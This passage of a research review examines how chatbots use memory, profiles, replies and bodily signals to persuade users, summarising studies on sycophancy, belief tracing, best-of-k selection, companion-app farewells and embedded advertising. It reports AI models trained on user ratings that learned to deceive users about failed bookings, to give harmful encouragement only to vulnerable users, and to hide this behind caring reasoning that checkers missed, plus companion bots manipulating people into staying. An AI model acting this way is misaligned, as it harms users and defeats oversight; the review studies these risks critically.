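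Searching the notes first helps with only part of the problem. With a strict similarity threshold, intrusions fell from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but the models failed on 97% of the cases where a stored fact would have helped. Having a second model choose the notes reduced intrusions from 50% to 31% and hardly changed sycophancy.

A likely reason is that a note can be on the same subject as a question without helping to answer it. A good filter can remove a note about the nurse's divorce when the question is about soup. But when the question is about how night work affects people's health, a filter that looks for related notes will let through the nurse's opinion of night work, even though that opinion is no evidence of the health effects.

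Users in one study also preferred personalised answers less often than answers that used no memories. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair used nine of their own memories, and the other used none. When the model was told to use memories where appropriate, people preferred the answer with memories 38.7% of the time and the one without them 41.9% of the time, and called the rest a tie. When it was told to personalise as much as possible, those figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

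Participants preferred the memory-based answers from GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5, but chose Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without memory about twice as often as those with it. The study selected pairs in which memory made a large difference, so it offers little evidence about the many replies that memory barely changes. Participants tended to like answers that used relevant memories and dislike answers that assumed more about them than the question had established.

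### Why a misplaced memory is not yet manipulation

An assistant may bring up the nurse's divorce in a recipe, or play down the risks of night work because the nurse does. The experiments suggest this happens because its notes about the nurse are in the same prompt as the question, and the model uses them when it should not. The behaviour can look like an attempt to influence the nurse, but many of the errors would not help anyone trying to persuade a user. In one type of failure that Pulipaka and colleagues identified, for example, the model applied the user's own attributes to somebody else in the question.

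Ordinary development could produce such errors unintentionally. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that two automatic evaluators chose the memory-based answer in 67% and 81% of comparisons, while participants chose it in 45%. If a company tuned its chatbot to score well with such evaluators, the chatbot would make more personal references than its users want.

Sycophancy also differs from most persuasion because it moves the chatbot's answer towards what the user already thinks, whereas a hospital that wants to fill shifts needs the nurse to accept a particular offer. Agreeing with the nurse could strengthen a belief that night work is harmless, which would suit the hospital, but it would equally strengthen a belief that the extra shifts are a bad deal.

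These replies can be harmful even without intent. By El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, a flattering answer that weakens the nurse's judgement could still be manipulative. *PersistBench* cannot show whether the replies have this effect, because its users are invented and it measures replies rather than changes in beliefs or decisions.

To show that a model exploits memory, a researcher would need a test like the one by Jiang and colleagues, but with the customer's weak point stored in memory instead of stated in the message. The researcher could store the note about fear of failure, ask about the Saturday shift, and check whether the model uses the fear as leverage more often when hidden instructions tell it to fill shifts. Pulipaka and colleagues stored personal facts in memory but did not give the model anything to sell.

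## How a message is fitted to one person during a conversation

A chatbot trying to persuade the nurse to take extra shifts can tailor its messages using a profile compiled before the conversation, the nurse's replies during it, or involuntary bodily signals such as a faster heartbeat. A persuader could combine all three, but researchers have mostly studied them separately.

### Predicting from past writing who will be persuaded

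Most facts in a profile are irrelevant to any given argument. The nurse's taste in music will not help anyone argue for a Saturday shift, but an old comment about letting colleagues down might. In *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches a person's past writing for material relevant to one argument, then predicts whether the argument will persuade that person.

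The data come from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. When a comment changes the poster's mind, the poster replies with a delta symbol, so the forum holds a public record of which arguments worked. The dataset contains 1,676 posts by 1,326 people who had each made at least 15 earlier posts or comments on Reddit. In the test set, the average post received 2.5 comments that earned a delta and 35 that did not.

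Suppose the nurse had posted there that hospitals should ban voluntary overtime. A language model takes the post and generates a question about something the post leaves out, such as whether the nurse cares more about free choice or about protecting colleagues. A search program finds the earlier posts that best match the question, and a second model condenses them into a short profile. A third model, the predictor, takes the post, the profile and somebody's comment, and gives a yes-or-no prediction of whether the comment would change the nurse's mind.

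Nobody had labelled which profiles were good, so the researchers judged each profile by how accurate the predictor was when using it. They generated 16 profiles from each group of past posts and trained the profile writer to produce more like the successful ones. They trained the question writer similarly, favouring questions that found posts which had contributed to successful profiles. One of the resulting profiles describes somebody who values enjoyment over getting their money's worth, and another describes somebody who would probably be swayed by logical arguments about flaws in the current legal system.

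The table compares predictions with and without these profiles. F1 is the 0-to-1 score used in the earlier tests of inferring people's interests. Ranking accuracy is the chance that the predictor rates a random successful comment above a random unsuccessful one, so guessing would give 50%.

| Predictor | F1, no profile | F1, with profile | Ranking accuracy, no profile | Ranking accuracy, with profile |
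|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 0.40 | 57% | 62% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.33 | 0.47 | 65% | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.25 | 0.28 | 64% | 63% |

Much of the larger Llama model's rise in F1, from 0.33 to 0.47, probably came from answering yes at a better rate rather than from getting better at telling good arguments from bad ones. F1 depends partly on how readily a model answers yes, but ranking accuracy does not, and the model's ranking accuracy rose by only three points. The test set was also small, with 168 posts by 69 people.

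Selecting the right material mattered more than having a lot of it. The larger Llama model had an F1 of 0.37 when given a person's ten latest posts without any profile, and 0.26 when given the 500 latest. Profiles limited to demographic facts did worse than trained profiles. The least useful past posts shared the argument's topic more often than the most useful ones did.

However, the most useful past posts differed widely between the three predictors. On average, two predictors' lists of the five most useful posts shared little more than one post. If a post were useful because it revealed how someone thinks, it should be similarly useful to different predictors. The disagreement suggests that the profiles are fitted partly to the quirks of the predictor.

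Language models are also poor judges of persuasion when they have no history to go on. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) gave eight models 3,016 pairs of ChangeMyView replies, one successful and one not, and asked them to judge each reply as if they were the poster. The models were wrong 41–46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was between 0.08 and 0.18. They gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. They also preferred replies that stayed close to the original post, whereas the human posters responded better to new material.

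Park and colleagues built their system to predict changes of mind, not to write messages. A persuader could have a chatbot draft several messages and send the one the predictor rates highest, but the published scores do not show how well this would work. Some people award deltas more readily than others, and a predictor can score well by recognising them. This would help a persuader choose whom to contact, but not what to say to the nurse. The scores also come from people on ChangeMyView, who, unlike the nurse, have asked strangers to change their minds.

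### What a chatbot learns from replies

The nurse's replies can correct a profile that is wrong or out of date, provided the chatbot asks useful questions and acts on the answers. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's o3 could do this. In the paper's game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects things the target may care about, such as AI safety or the speed of AI development, and the target knows only some of these effects. Two particular facts will win the target over, but the persuader has to withhold others, because a target who learns everything will choose a different proposal.

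The persuader could see what the target knew and wanted in half of the set-ups, and had to find out in the others. The target was either a program that weighed only the facts, a person acting out preferences the researchers had assigned, or a person with their own preferences. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

| Target | o3, shown the target's mind | o3, not shown | Human persuader, shown | Human persuader, not shown |
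|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 65% | 6% | 22% | 29% |
| Person with assigned preferences | 66% | 51% | 35% | 34% |
| Person with own preferences | 94% | 43% | 54% | 37% |

o3 tried to persuade the program, which answered questions truthfully but never volunteered anything. It made excellent use of information it had been given but failed when it had to ask for that information. It asked fewer questions than the human persuaders and revealed about twice as many facts, which often made its argument fail.

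When o3 tried to persuade people without seeing their preferences, it succeeded about half the time, even though it asked less than one question per game on average. People often volunteer what they care about, and they may also be swayed by the number of arguments. So a chatbot can persuade someone without working out what they want, for example by giving a nurse six reasons to take a shift without learning which one mattered.

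The rise from 43% to 94% suggests that a profile supplied beforehand can help a great deal. But those figures come from 23 and 18 games, after the researchers excluded about two-thirds of the games in that experiment, mostly because the target's first choice did not fit their stated preferences. When the researchers excluded fewer games, the difference was not statistically significant. o3 was released in April 2025, and newer models may be better at asking questions.

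### Tracing a belief from turn to turn

Belief tracing means keeping a running estimate of someone's position and revising it after each turn. A chatbot could estimate the position from the person's replies, using Bayes' rule in its odds form:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{reply} \mid \text{leaning towards yes})}{P(\text{reply} \mid \text{leaning towards no})}$$

Suppose the chatbot starts with even odds that the nurse will accept the shift. The nurse writes that the money would help. If someone leaning towards yes is three times as likely to write this as someone leaning towards no, the odds become 3 to 1, or 75%. The chatbot then mentions how short-staffed the ward is, and the nurse answers that the last short-staffed night was unbearable. If that reply is four times as likely from someone leaning towards no, the odds fall to 3 to 4, or about 43%. The drop suggests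 that mentioning staffing backfired, so the chatbot can return to money in its next message. These ratios are invented, and a real system would have to learn them from data.

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), Moore, Goodman and colleagues had people talk to GPT-5 about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid" and rate their agreement from 0 to 100 after each of its messages. Of the 84 people whose ratings the researchers sorted into groups, 44 ended only about 4 points closer to the chatbot's side on average. The other 40 moved about 44 points, typically shifting sharply in the first few turns and then drifting part of the way back.

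A survey taken only before and after the conversation would miss that early peak. A company could exploit the peak by asking for a decision before people start to drift back, although nobody has tested whether this works. The two groups may not be distinct types of people, because the sorting method divides any sample into however many groups the researcher chooses, and the split here mostly reflected how far people moved overall. Rating the same claim repeatedly can also change the ratings, for example by encouraging people to stay consistent.

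Developers can also track the beliefs of a simulated listener, which costs far less than recruiting people. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, used one to train a small persuasive model. They gave the listener a hidden personality, including a reason for resisting, such as a dislike of pressure. After each of the listener's replies, the software copied the conversation and asked the listener three yes-or-no questions in the copy, including whether it felt more open to the proposal than before. It then deleted the copy, so the persuader never saw the questions.

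For each question, the researchers subtracted the probability that the listener would answer no from the probability that it would answer yes. The average over the three questions is the belief score $B_t$ after turn $t$, and the reward for that turn is

$$r_t = \frac{B_t - B_{t-1}}{2}$$

Because the reward depends on how much the listener changes, the persuader gets no reward for a listener who was already agreeable. It also learns which turns helped, whereas a single reward at the end would apply equally to good and bad messages. The trained model won full agreement in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios, compared with 35.8% for the best version trained only on final outcomes and 25.8% for the best of five ordinary models. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) reports a similar benefit from re-estimating the listener's personality at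 every turn, also in simulation.

There is good reason to doubt that such gains carry over to people. Moore and colleagues found that when ordinary language models played the listener, a program that just repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false" persuaded them more than GPT-5's arguments did. A persuader trained on such a listener could learn to repeat claims instead of arguing for them. The listener that Liu and colleagues built is supposed to become more resistant when a persuader repeats itself, but the researchers wrote that rule themselves, and no human took part in the test.

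Moore and colleagues tried to build a more realistic simulated listener. It holds a network of related beliefs, in which the belief that short videos damage attention might support the belief that social media make people stupid. The software splits each incoming message into separate claims, treats each claim as evidence for or against particular beliefs, updates the network, and writes a reply to match. Repetition changed the listener's beliefs less than real arguments did. A language model scored its conversations 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and about 65 for ordinary simulated listeners. However, it was only slightly better than the ordinary ones at matching the final beliefs of people who had started from similar positions.

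### Choosing the best of several replies

A chatbot can also adapt to someone without any explicit estimate of what they believe. Language models choose words partly at random, so the same model can write many different replies to the same message. In best-of-*k* selection, it writes *k* candidates, a reward model scores them, and the software sends the one with the highest score. A reward model is a model trained to score candidate replies, here by how persuasive they are likely to be. If $h$ is the conversation so far, $u$ the user profile and $y_1, \dots, y_k$ the candidates, the software sends

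$$y^* = \underset{y \in \{y_1, \dots, y_k\}}{\arg\max}\; r(h, u, y)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. The nurse's last message is part of $h$, so the ranking can change after every reply. The profile enters through $u$. If the notes mention a fear of failure, a candidate about proving oneself may score higher than one about pay.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used this method with real people in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 political conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how persuasive it would turn out to be. They then used it to choose each reply from 12 candidates in one study and 20 in another. In a random half of the conversations, they also gave it the person's initial opinion, their explanation of it, and details such as age, education and party, to test whether this information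 improved the choice.

A toy case shows how much selection can achieve. Imagine 12 independent candidates whose true effects on the nurse's opinion follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point on a 0–100 scale. The highest of 12 draws from such a curve is on average 1.63 points above the mean. A perfect reward model would always find that candidate, so selection would gain 1.63 points over sending a random reply. A useless one would gain nothing. In between, when scores and true effects together follow a two-dimensional bell curve, the expected gain is

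$$\text{gain} = \rho \times \sigma \times m_k = 0.3 \times 1 \times 1.63 \approx 0.5 \text{ points}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the score and the true effect (0.3 in this example), $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true effects, and $m_k$ is the average highest value among $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. On average, the winning candidate's score is 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, but its true effect is only about 0.5 above, because the top score is often partly due to the reward model's errors.

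Adding more candidates soon stops helping much. The gain would be 0.56 points with 20 candidates and 0.75 with 100. Doubling the correlation to 0.6 would double the gain. Personal data can help a reward model only by raising this correlation. If the nurse's profile raised it from 0.30 to 0.35, the gain would rise from 0.49 to 0.57 points. Only the correlation across different replies to the same person matters, so selecting replies with a reward model that merely recognises persuadable people would produce no gain.

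How much the possible replies differ in persuasiveness matters just as much. If a chatbot writes 12 versions of the same argument, picking the best one adds little. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this as one reason the method gained 2.3 percentage points with open models but only about 0.6 with commercial ones, whose replies may be more uniform.

The gain in the toy example is for one reply, and the study's conversations averaged seven turns. Multiplying the gain by seven would overstate the total, because the second-best argument often repeats the best one, and the opinion of a person who has already agreed can shift less. The candidates are also not independent, since one model wrote them all from the same prompt.

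The formula does not reward accuracy or take account of the nurse's interests. If a misleading reply has the highest score, the software sends it, even if nobody instructed the model to mislead. The nurse sees only the reply that is sent, and would have to see the eleven rejected ones to notice that the software kept choosing replies that appealed to guilt. A company could use the same procedure with a reward model trained on user approval instead of persuasion.

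### Signals the person does not mean to send

People can choose what they type but have little control over their heartbeat. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot becomes more persuasive when it secretly receives bodily signals such as heart rate. They recruited 24 people through university channels, who wore a virtual-reality headset with a heart-rate sensor and cameras that measure pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions the person had chosen from a list of everyday topics.

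In two of the conversations, the software gave the model data on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during the latest turn, along with their resting levels. It also instructed the model to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and not mention the signals. In the other two, it left out the data and these instructions. The headset looked the same throughout. During the first two conversations, one with sensing and one without, participants did not know the chatbot could receive the signals.

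In those first two conversations, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 when sensing was on and 2.33 when it was off. Across all four conversations, people's opinions shifted at least one point towards the chatbot's side in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53%) and 12 of 46 without it (26%). These counts exclude three conversations in which the person started out neutral. On average, opinions moved 0.57 points further with sensing than without it, on a seven-point scale.

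These estimates are imprecise because they come from only 24 people. The 95% confidence interval is 0.66 to 2.17 points for the ratings and 0.06 to 1.07 for opinion movement, so the true shift in opinion could be close to zero. Each person contributed up to four of the 93 conversations, so the conversations are not independent, although the analysis allows for this. Each conversation also covered a different topic, and some opinions are easier to shift than others.

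#### What happened after people were told

Before the third conversation, the experimenter told participants that the chatbot would read their heart rate and pupil size. In the next two conversations, sensing raised persuasiveness ratings by only 0.33 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and ratings dropped overall. Disclosure may have protected people, but other changes during the session could also explain these results. Disclosure always came halfway through, because participants could not forget what they had learned. By then they were also more tired, more familiar with the chatbot's way of arguing, and perhaps discussing topics they cared about less.

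Wei and colleagues checked whether ratings had fallen gradually, as they might if participants were getting tired, and instead found a sudden drop at the halfway point. That makes disclosure a more plausible cause, but anything else that changed at the break could also have caused the drop. A better test would be to make the disclosure to a random half of participants at the start and compare them with the rest.

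The amount people's opinions moved did not clearly change after disclosure. The sample is too small to rule out an effect, but people may well rate a chatbot as less persuasive while being persuaded just as much. Knowing about the sensors also did not help people spot the sensors' influence. One participant who knew about them "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

#### Why this is not evidence of emotion reading

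The study did not check the model's guesses about emotions against what participants felt. Heart rate and pupil size are also ambiguous signs of emotion. A racing heart may mean anger, excitement or the effort of thinking of a reply within the 50-second limit. The headset recorded heart rate only once a second, which is too coarse for detailed analysis.

The study also cannot separate the effect of the signals from that of the instructions that came with them. In an earlier test by the same researchers, judges who did not know how each reply had been produced saw signs of adaptation to emotion in 99.6% of judgements when the model had both signals and instructions, 15% when it had only instructions, and 3% when it had only signals. The combination visibly changed the replies, but a reply can be adapted to an emotion that the person does not have.

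The chatbot's style also changed. With sensing on, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% with sensing off, and conversations were slightly shorter. Participants may simply have found statements more convincing than questions. To test this, researchers could keep the instructions but give the model another person's heart rate and pupil size. If the chatbot were just as persuasive with the wrong person's signals, its advantage could not have come from reading participants' emotions.

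## Whose goals the chatbot serves: user ratings, engagement and advertising

In most of the persuasion experiments so far, researchers told or trained the chatbot to change someone's mind. But a chatbot can also manipulate people when nobody has asked it to. Companies want their chatbots to earn good ratings, keep users talking and sell things, and manipulating the nurse could help with all three.

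### What a chatbot can learn from a thumbs-up

After a language model learns to predict text, its developer usually trains it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, a person or a program scores them, and the software adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers have usually paid annotators to do the scoring. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are free and reflect what customers like, so companies have good reason to train on them too.

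Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used simulated users to test what such training could produce. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all their scenarios. Other language models played the users and rated the replies, and the reward measured only the users' approval. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest version of the chatbot, then trained it towards replies that users liked and away from those they disliked.

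| Scenario | What the simulated users liked | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish and leave out the dangers |
| Booking a trip with a faulty booking tool | Not hearing about the error | Say the booking had worked, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful, such as smoking | The short-term pleasure of having tried it | Leave out the drawbacks so that the user would go ahead |
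| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The chatbot picked up these habits within a few rounds. Google's Gemma-2 models did too, including one more than three times the size of the Llama model.

### Singling out 2% of users

Most people who ask for help with a drug problem probably don't want encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. "Gameable" users, whose backstories suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, approved of harmful encouragement. The other users, whose backstories described them as independent, preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while advising everyone else properly.

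A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose gameable users give a thumbs-up to 90% of encouraging replies and 30% of honest ones, while other users approve of 10% and 80%. The average approval rates for three ways of behaving are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{always honest:}\quad & 0.02 \times 0.3 + 0.98 \times 0.8 = 79.0\% \\
\text{always encouraging:}\quad & 0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.1 = 11.6\% \\
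\text{encouraging only gameable users:}\quad & 0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.8 = 80.2\%
\end{aligned}
$$

Training on user approval favours the last of these. A company that tracked only average satisfaction would see it rise by about one point and might well be pleased.

Targeting raises overall approval only if the chatbot rarely mistakes one kind of user for the other. With these numbers, a chatbot that recognised 80% of gameable users would lose approval overall if it wrongly encouraged more than about 1.4% of the rest. The hypothetical detector of weakness to guilt described earlier, which wrongly flagged 10% of people, would be far too inaccurate. The experiment made gameable users easy to recognise by writing the relevant trait into their backstories. Williams and colleagues report that targeting also emerged when the text did not call these users gullible, but some consistent difference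 still distinguished them from the rest. In a real product, the chatbot's memory could reveal such a difference, as with the ChatGPT user whose saved notes recorded that they relied heavily on its advice.

Paid annotators are harder to target because the model usually has no information about who will rate its reply. It can therefore learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

### Remedies that made the manipulation subtler

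Williams and colleagues found that mixing standard safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. They also had GPT-4o mini check the conversations and discard harmful ones before training. That often helped, but in the booking scenario the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned to steer users away from booking at all. This manipulation is harder for a checker to spot, because asking whether the user really wants to travel in such bad weather looks like ordinary advice.

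Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the harmful advice. When 2% of users had ratings that could be gamed, the trained chatbot scored no worse than the original. Adding safety examples to the training data improved its scores, but it still gave harmful advice.

When the researchers let the model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. This reasoning may not show how the model reached its answer, but a company checking it for bad intentions would mostly have found expressions of concern for the user.

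The experiment is two years old and involved small models, conversations of one or two turns, and no real people. The researchers call the feedback in the smoking-type scenario unrealistic. They also chose scenarios where they expected problems, so the results show that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does. Jiang and colleagues' customer service test used newer models but gave them a hidden sales goal, so it doesn't show whether ratings alone would have the same effect.

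### Sycophancy in a released product

The evidence from real products is better for sycophancy, a milder way of earning approval. If people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, training on their ratings will make a model more agreeable. Williams and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that models tend to confirm users' beliefs, with some evidence that training on human feedback contributes. How much it contributes is unclear, because models may also learn sycophancy from their original training text. In the political scenario, the model was already quite sycophantic before the new training.

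In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had unintentionally made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The episode supports the basic mechanism that Williams and colleagues described, although it involved general flattery rather than targeting a vulnerable minority.

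### Persuasion in ordinary conversations

Models also use persuasive techniques when people simply ask for information or advice. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, starting from Reddit questions about marketing, politics, mental health and how things work. They told the model to be persuasive in some conversations and gave it little instruction in the others. Another model then labelled the techniques in each reply.

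Of 7,657 replies written without an instruction to persuade, all but three contained at least one persuasion technique. The most common was the logical appeal, which appeared in 69% of replies. A logical appeal can be rational persuasion, as when a chatbot gives the nurse a sound reason to rest. Framing, which stresses one side of the facts, appeared in 34% and is more worrying because it can become cherry-picking. The audit counted techniques and did not measure whether the replies changed anyone's mind.

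The models chose techniques based much more on the topic than on how the simulated user replied. They used encouragement in 53% of replies about mental health, compared with 20% overall. The mix of techniques was similar whether the user argued, vented or asked for facts.

People used fewer techniques than the chatbots did. About 63% of 372 popular Reddit comments on the same questions contained at least one, though a short comment has less room for them than a long chatbot reply. The comments relied more on negative emotions and personal experience, and only the commenters used threats.

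Telling the models to persuade made them use framing more often, in about 53% of replies. It also cut the share of replies that encouraged the user to reflect from about 21% to 4%. A hospital that told its chatbot to fill shifts might therefore get one that rarely encourages nurses to think about whether to take a shift.

### Companion apps that make it harder to leave

Apps that earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertisements benefit when users stay longer. Some users of companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, say goodbye before they leave, and this gives the app an obvious chance to try to keep them. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found farewells in 12–23% of conversations across three datasets, and more often in long conversations.

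The researchers then had GPT-4o play a user on six popular apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, the user chatted briefly and said goodbye, and two people judged whether the chatbot's reply was emotionally manipulative. They found manipulation in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 27% on Character.ai and 14% on Chai. They found none on Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The paper's average of 37% excludes Flourish. The average for all six apps is 31%.

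The audit does not show where these answers came from. A company might have instructed its chatbot to keep users talking, or trained its model to increase engagement. On Character.ai, users create the characters, so someone may have written a possessive partner because they enjoy the drama.

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with one of six randomly assigned answers, and the person could then leave or keep chatting. In a separate study, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

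| Chatbot's answer to the farewell | Further messages sent | Further time spent | Intention to quit, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.2 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 1.6 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.5 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 1.0 | 43 seconds | 48 |
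| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 0.9 | 42 seconds | 70 |

The paper reports that engagement increased by up to 14 times, but the comparison group sent almost no messages. In absolute terms, the most effective tactic kept people for about 80 seconds longer. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative answer, 75% repeated that they were leaving, and 43% replied politely, as they might to a person. Anger explained some of the extra messages. Although the pleading answer looks like a guilt appeal, guilt did not explain why people stayed, perhaps because they had only just met Jessie.

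When a chatbot appealed to the fear of missing out by hinting that it had one more thing to say, curiosity kept people chatting. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation. It did not make people expect to enjoy continuing any more than a neutral farewell did.

The hint was also the safest tactic for a company. People who read it found it more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but they were no more inclined to quit. A company that tested several replies and kept the one that held users longest without increasing cancellations would probably choose the hint, even if nobody there intended to manipulate users. But these people were judging a fictional app, and real cancellations could differ.

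All the answers were fixed texts that used nothing about the individual. A companion with memory could mention the nurse's loneliness after the divorce, but these experiments don't show how much that would add.

### Advertisements woven into the answer

*Ads that Talk Back* (2024) tested a chatbot that advertises inside its own answers. The researchers gave each of 179 Americans one of three chatbots. The first had no advertisements, the second put product suggestions in its replies without disclosing that they were advertisements, and the third did the same but added a small "Sponsored" link. Half of each group used GPT-3.5 and the rest used GPT-4o. Participants believed the study was about the chatbot's personality. For about half an hour they wrote stories, planned meals and drafted cover letters, while the software built a profile of each person from their messages and used it to tailor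 the advertisements.

Depending on the group, 67–88% of the people who received advertisements noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that these were advertising. Some assumed that the chatbot had mentioned a company because it was popular. Of the 58 people who had the "Sponsored" link, 29 did not notice it and no more than four clicked on it. About 18 people asked the chatbot about the advertisements instead. One participant complained that it had denied being paid to advertise.

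People rated GPT-4o as more helpful and credible when it included hidden advertisements than when it had none. Some mistook the product links for references. Labelling the advertisements lowered the ratings, but those for helpfulness and credibility were still higher than without advertisements. The differences are uncertain because each group had only about 30 people.

The higher ratings did not mean better answers. In a separate test, GPT-4o scored another model's replies lower in every category when they contained advertisements. One participant thought it inappropriate that their cover letter praised the design tool Canva. A company that trains on user ratings might still conclude from this experiment that advertisements improve its chatbot.

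The study did not measure purchases, so the evidence that the advertisements influenced anyone comes from what participants said. It also had no group that saw unpersonalised advertisements of the same kind, so it cannot show how much the profiles contributed. The chatbot advertised in every reply where the product was even remotely relevant, which probably made the advertising easier to notice than a company would want.

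### Where chats, purchases and emails go

A company can use personal data to choose an advertisement shown separately from the chatbot's answer, or to shape the answer itself. The source of a separate loan advertisement is fairly clear to the nurse, but if the chatbot recommends the loan while discussing the nurse's bills, the nurse has no neutral answer to compare with the recommendation.

| Company and data | Chooses advertisements | Shapes answers |
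|---|---|---|
| Meta: conversations with its AI | Yes, since December 2025 in most regions | Yes, under Instagram's revised policy |
| Meta: activity reported by other businesses | Yes, for years | Yes, since July 2026 in the US and some other countries |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT conversations and memories | Yes, for some users since February 2026 | Yes, through memory |
| Google: Gmail, Photos and Drive, if the user connects them | Yes, since October 2026 | Yes |

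Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to choose which posts and advertisements they see on its platforms. Meta (2025) gives the example of someone who chats about hiking and may later see an advertisement for boots. The company says it does not base advertisements on conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. The exclusion for health would cover the nurse's burnout, but the list does not include money worries or divorce.

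According to Naidu's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (2025), Facebook's revised policy also covers what other people tell the AI about a user. The nurse's sister could therefore disclose the divorce by asking Meta AI how to help. Naidu's *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (2025) adds that Instagram's policy lets Meta use information from across its products to personalise features, content and advertisements within its AI.

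Data also flow from advertising to the chatbot. Businesses have long told Meta what people buy and which games they play, so that it can choose advertisements. Meta announced in *Better Personalization and Changes to Controls for Your Activity From Other Businesses* (2026) that it would also use this information to personalise AI responses and the Facebook feed. The information includes visits to websites that contain Meta's tracking code, according to Social Media Today. Users can turn off the personalisation, but Meta still collects the data (Gangwar, *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites*, 2026). A chatbot may therefore adapt its advice to things the nurse never told it.

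Microsoft began running advertisements in Bing Chat, now called Copilot, in 2023. By November 2026, advertisements were also appearing in Bing's AI Mode, in follow-up questions in Google's AI Mode, and while ChatGPT users waited for images, according to Digital Matters' *Ads in AI Answers* (2026). OpenAI says it will not let advertising alter ChatGPT's replies, but Tang and Shin, who worked on the embedded-advertisement experiment, think personalised advertisements inside the replies are only a step away (*You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, 2026).

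In 2017, Google promised not to use the content of people's Gmail for personalised advertising. On 16 October 2026, it added an exception for people who choose to make data from Gmail, Photos or Drive available to other Google services that show personalised advertisements (*The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy*, 2026). One such service is Personal Intelligence, which lets the Gemini chatbot and Google Search look through these sources to personalise their answers. The connected data can also shape advertisements in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, according to *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads* (Osmundson, 2026). A nurse who connects Gmail for help with travel plans may therefore also be giving Google data it can use to choose advertisements.

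Connecting more accounts also creates more ways for data to leak. Several US states are investigating Meta's AI agent Muse, which connects to other apps, over reports that it showed users other people's bank balances, according to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026).

A company that profits from personal details has a reason to seek more of them. One critic told Fortune (2025) that Meta's chatbot might start nudging people to disclose things that make them easier to target. Tang and Shin likewise warn that a chatbot can keep probing for information until the user provides it. Neither presents evidence that a commercial chatbot does this for advertisers.

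If a chatbot company is sold or goes bankrupt, its stored conversations may pass to a new owner. When confiding in the chatbot, the nurse could not have known who that owner would be or what it would want.

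## How much personal data adds to persuasion

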